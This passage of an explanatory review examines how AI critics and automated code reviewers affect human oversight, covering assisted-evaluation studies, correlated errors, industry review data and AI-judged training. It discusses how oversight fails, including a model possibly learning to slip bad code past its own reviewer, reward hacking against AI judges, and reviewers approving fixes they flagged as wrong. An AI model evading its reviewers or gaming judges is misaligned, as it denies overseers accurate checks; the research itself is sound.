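In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from a version of Claude Sonnet. The researchers tried to prevent over-reliance by showing the answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. Even so, people became less likely to be right on items that Sonnet got wrong. The table converts the reported percentages into correct verdicts per 1,000 items.

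| | Items | Right alone | Right with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected 56 fewer of Sonnet's errors, a drop of over 40%. With a second kind of help, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. This raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but lowered people's accuracy where Gemini was wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. If developers want human oversight mainly to catch the AI's errors, this second kind of help is worse than the rise in overall accuracy suggests.

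On a set of tests for detecting lies, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its other answers was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. People judged detailed unsafe plans by AI agents correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions, and 84.9% with Gemini's help. But people with help were better at recognizing safe plans, so help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans in general.

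The effect of help varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions about bias and fairness by over 30 points, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points. Some of that loss may come from poor suggestions, because the assistant had no web search for those questions, although the version of Sonnet in the comparison did. People also took much longer with some kinds of help without becoming consistently more accurate. Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so the differences may not all be due to the help itself. Neither 2026 study tested a critic that only lists flaws. Evaluators might rely on such a critic less because it doesn't offer a replacement answer, or they might take a short list of flaws as a sign that the rest is fine.

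### When the critic and the writer make the same mistakes

Even an evaluator who uses a critic carefully gets no help with flaws that the critic overlooks. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a library function returns zero for an empty list, and it writes a program that relies on this. A critic built from the same model will probably miss the bug because it has learned the same error.

Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to answer and to criticize, so that any mistake it could recognize when answering, it could also recognize when criticizing. This guards against a writer that produces flaws its critic is too weak to understand, but not against mistakes that come from a gap in the model's knowledge.

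A critic from another developer may catch more of these, as Song's experiment with planted errors suggested, but different models also make many of the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how closely two judges' errors matched, on a scale where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means both judges were wrong on exactly the same items. The score was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for unassisted people and a model.

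If two judges were each wrong on 35% of items and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 12%. In the study, Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong on about 25% of items, while a person and a model were both wrong on 21% to 22%. People were therefore right on more of the items a model got wrong than a second model was, although they were slightly less accurate overall. That advantage shrinks if people see the AI's answer first and adopt its errors.

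When the AI's and the labelers' verdicts are kept separate, someone has to decide which to trust. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when it was confident and the labelers' majority when it wasn't. This raised accuracy on the full set of sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when labelers also saw the quotations. They chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

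The same approach worked less well on the broader sets of tasks. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone. Shi and colleagues calculated that always picking the right source would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. They tried several rules for choosing between the sources in 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it was higher for the right one only about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A rule that sends people only the cases where the AI is unsure will therefore leave many of its confident mistakes unchecked.

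## Did the gains reach model training and everyday review work?

Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 paper tested whether critics lead to better-trained models. Some software companies have since made automated reviewers part of everyday work, and their programmers act on many of the comments. Evidence on whether these reviewers save people time is mixed, and in some places they have taken over reviews that people used to do.

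### The missing experiment

An ideal test would train two models with RLHF, one using labelers who judge code with a critic's help and one using labelers who work alone, and compare the code the models write. McAleese and colleagues described this test but didn't run it because it was expensive. They assumed instead that if labelers catch more bugs, their labels will train a better model. Saunders and colleagues had also left training on assisted judgments as a next step. They measured how well their model could write answers, detect flaws and criticize them, partly to estimate how such training would go without running it.

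McAleese and colleagues gave a reason to doubt their own assumption. A critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and if it biases all labelers in the same direction, their labels may train a worse model. An invented example shows how this could happen even as the labels become more accurate.

Suppose labelers compare 1,000 pairs of programs. In 200 of them, the better program is short and has no redundant safety checks, and the critic regularly flags this as a risk.

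| | Right choices in the 200 pairs | Right choices in the other 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 140 (70%) | 560 (70%) | 700 |
| With the critic | 40 (20%) | 760 (95%) | 800 |

Labelers working alone make many mistakes, but they choose correctly more often than not in both groups, so a reward model can still learn the right preference. If 70% of choices favor the better program, the formula that links scores to probabilities puts it about 0.85 points ahead. With the critic, its lead grows to 2.9 points in the larger group, but it trails by 1.4 points in the smaller group. A programmer model trained on these scores would learn to add needless checks, even though the labelers made 100 more correct choices with the critic.

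The 2021 book project did train on judgments from people who relied on a model's lower-level summaries, which shows that a model can learn from judgments that depend on AI output. But the researchers had no matching model trained by people who had read the books, so they couldn't compare training with and without the model's help.

### Experiments that come close

Later studies have changed the labels in other ways and tracked the effect on the trained model. *RLTHF* (2025) combined AI labels with human labels for a targeted 6% or 7% of the data. A reward model trained on this mixture then relabeled the whole set, and the researchers trained a language model on the relabeled data.

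A model trained only on GPT-4o's labels had a win rate of 49.2% on a set of dialogues, compared with 55.7% for one trained only on human labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, the rates were closer, at 59.2% and 60.2%. The method that combined the two kinds of labels beat both models on both sets. It also beat a version in which people labeled the same number of examples chosen at random, so the choice of which examples people labeled affected the final model. But the labelers had no critiques to read, so the study doesn't test what critiques would add.

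*EnGRICH* (2026) trained a model to judge answers using critiques written by people, then used that judge to train a small language model. The small model's score on Arena-Hard, a test made of difficult user requests, rose from 15.2 to 21.4. With a judge trained only on which answer people preferred, it rose to 19.2. On a test of following instructions, the critique-trained judge raised the score from 84.8 to 87.1, while the preference-only judge lowered it to 83.7.

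The reasons behind a judgment therefore seem to contain information that can improve the final model, which is encouraging for critiques in general. But *EnGRICH* didn't test the risk McAleese and colleagues described, where a model writes the critiques and labelers adopt its biases.

### Short programs and single critiques

The tests of CriticGPT also covered a narrow kind of work. The critic reviewed one short answer at a time, of the kind ChatGPT produced in 2024, and couldn't look through a larger code base. McAleese and colleagues left out bugs spread over many lines, help given in several steps, code spread over many files, and the work of AI agents that act for hours.

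OpenAI added in its announcement that if a task is extremely complex, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge the answer correctly. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), proposes debate for cases where people struggle to tell whether a critique is accurate.

The gap between those tests and current work is large. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote about a million lines of code and supporting files in five months. They submitted this work as roughly 1,500 pull requests, proposed changes that someone normally reviews before they are added to the main code. The requests averaged about 670 lines each, while the programs with inserted bugs in CriticGPT's training data averaged less than a page. Single agent runs regularly lasted more than six hours.

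### From labeling aid to code reviewer

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labeling pipeline. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described a different use, their code reviewer for working programmers, and reported no results for assisted labeling.

By October 2025, this reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company.

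| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Comments inside OpenAI that led the author to change the code | 52.7% |
| The same, for comments on code written by people | 53% |
| The same, for comments on code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 46% |
| Pull requests written entirely by Codex that received comments | 36% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | over 80% |

These figures show that programmers use the reviewer, but they don't measure its accuracy. Programmers often had Codex make the change, so following a doubtful comment took little effort. Some comments they ignored may have been right. The false-alarm rate could therefore be higher or lower than the 47.3% of comments that led to no change.

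Other companies' figures have the same limits. *Automated Code Review In Practice* reports that programmers at the appliance maker Beko marked 73.8% of an automated reviewer's comments as resolved, but most of those surveyed saw only a minor improvement in code quality.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said, "you get flooded with false positives, and then you miss the real issues".

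The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so the model might learn to get bad code past its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues look for this by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues on Codex's code and on people's code. So far, they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The comparison can't reveal a bug that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing, because the reviewer leaves no comment about it.

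They also tested the reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious issues. But it consistently found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as its computing power was reduced.

Trębacz and colleagues say fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, but they give no figures or comparison group. They also say the reviewer doesn't slow teams down, but don't report how much time people spend on review.

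### Does AI review save people's time?

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials at Meta of a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and proposes code to fix the problem. In the first trial, reviewers could see the proposed fixes, and reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers were checking the fixes too. In the second, the tool showed its fixes to the code's author but kept them collapsed for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared.

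This tool doesn't criticize code, so the trials aren't a direct test of critics, but they show that AI output can take up reviewers' time even when it is meant for someone else. A critique also gives the reviewer more to read, so it saves time only if checking it takes less time than the searching it replaces.

In *DeputyDev*, Khare, Saini and colleagues (2025) report that an AI code reviewer produced statistically significant reductions in review time, both per pull request and per line of code, in an A/B test with over 200 engineers at TATA 1mg, an Indian healthcare company. The tool, also called DeputyDev, divides the review by type of flaw. Separate agents look for security holes, errors, slow code, poor documentation, code that is hard to maintain, and departures from the business requirements. Each agent reconsiders its first draft before DeputyDev combines the results, and a human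 then reviews the code.

TATA 1mg sells DeputyDev to other companies, so it has a financial interest in the result. The reported times also seem to be elapsed time. Before DeputyDev, a pull request waited an average of 73 hours for a reviewer and then spent another 82 hours in review, and much of that must also have been waiting time. If developers fix routine faults before a colleague looks at the code, they may shorten the wait without saving much of the colleague's working time.

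Shorter reviews could also mean less careful reading. To tell, researchers need to know which bugs reviewers missed. Tufano and colleagues had this information in their small controlled experiment, and they found no significant time saving.

### One company's reviewers under load

The most detailed field evidence concerns what happens when AI tools write more code than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

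By April 2026, the company had reached that goal. Monthly pull requests were 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

The next table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The counts are approximate.

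| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more code changes in total than before. But they approved almost all of the additional changes without comment or did not review them at all, and the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI review at this company mostly covered work that people no longer had time to review.

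AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other requests, after He and colleagues accounted for the author, the month and the size of the change. The AI-written requests drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The company had labeled which requests were AI-written, and these may have been more complex in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

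The quality measures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to submit a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out hidden problems, because nobody undoes a change over a bug they haven't noticed, and code can become harder to maintain long before anyone has to fix it.

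The study also can't isolate the effect of AI review, because the volume of code, the tools and the review rules all changed over the same period. The company was unusual in setting no limit on spending for AI tools.

### When the critic gives the verdict

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI went further and made human review of its pull requests optional. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises the code until they approve it, then often merges the change. The team handed over this work because people's capacity to check had become the bottleneck. People still set priorities, decide what counts as acceptable and check the results, and Codex refers decisions to them when human judgment is needed.

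The handover left the team with poor AI-written code, which it at one point spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote its standards into the repository and had agents do regular cleanups. Lopopolo warns that the method depends heavily on how the team built this project, and that the team doesn't know how well the design of an entirely agent-written system will hold up over years.

Some model training also uses automated evaluation. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes the choices that labelers make in RLHF. In Constitutional AI, an early example introduced by Bai and colleagues in 2022, the judging model follows written principles. People then oversee the general rules instead of individual labels, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI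 also relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code.

Letting the critic decide departs from its original purpose of helping a person judge. McAleese and colleagues contrasted that purpose with using critiques to improve a model's own output. If the critic decides, a more informative critique no longer improves anyone's judgment. Human judgment still affects training through the rules, the critic's training data and any later spot checks.

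Even a correct critique can have no effect in such a system. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) had Claude 5.5 models review code fixes that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about what the code did and approved it anyway. At high effort, the Haiku model approved 28 wrong fixes, and 16 of those reviews described the actual defect. A person reading those 16 reviews could have stopped the fixes, but a program that reads only the verdict would let them through. The models may have interpreted the instructions as not requiring the missing behavior, but the researchers didn't check this.

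The main argument for removing the human judge is the amount of labor required. Unassisted labelers needed 50 minutes per critique in 2024. At that rate, reviewing 100,000 pull requests a day would take over 10,000 people working eight hours each.

AI labels can also train a model about as well as human ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained two chat assistants from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from a reward model trained on human labels, the other from a reward model trained on labels Claude produced without human supervision. A separate reward model scored the two assistants about equally on average. The second assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, perhaps because the human labels were better there. Human labels therefore still seemed to help on code, the subject CriticGPT was built for.

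The case against AI judges is that their mistakes are more systematic than people's. The GRAPE paper repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and of AI feedback as consistent but biased. Training can average out noise but will learn a consistent bias, as in the example of the needless safety checks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes a similar point and notes that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality. Human labelers also share blind spots, so the difference is one of degree.

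Using several AI judges helps less than using several people if the AI judges notice the same things. Some evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, the scientists judged 81.8% correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer. Adding one AI reviewer to a group of people therefore contributes new points, while replacing the whole group with AI reviewers loses many of the points people would have raised.

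The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of respondents called the AI reviews useful, but almost half said the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

Some researchers still use a critic but have it debate an opponent before an AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debates to produce training rewards because human labels are expensive and a model in training may exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a critic alongside the model whose solutions it attacks. This is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task well.

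In the second paper's main experiments, the critic's reward stopped improving fairly early. The researchers then trained the critic alone, against a fixed model, and rewarded it for matching the known right answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, so it was capable of more than it had learned from the AI judge's verdicts. They could discover this only because they already had the right answers. Without an answer key, someone has to establish what is right before anyone can check the AI judge, and OpenAI first built critics to help people do that.
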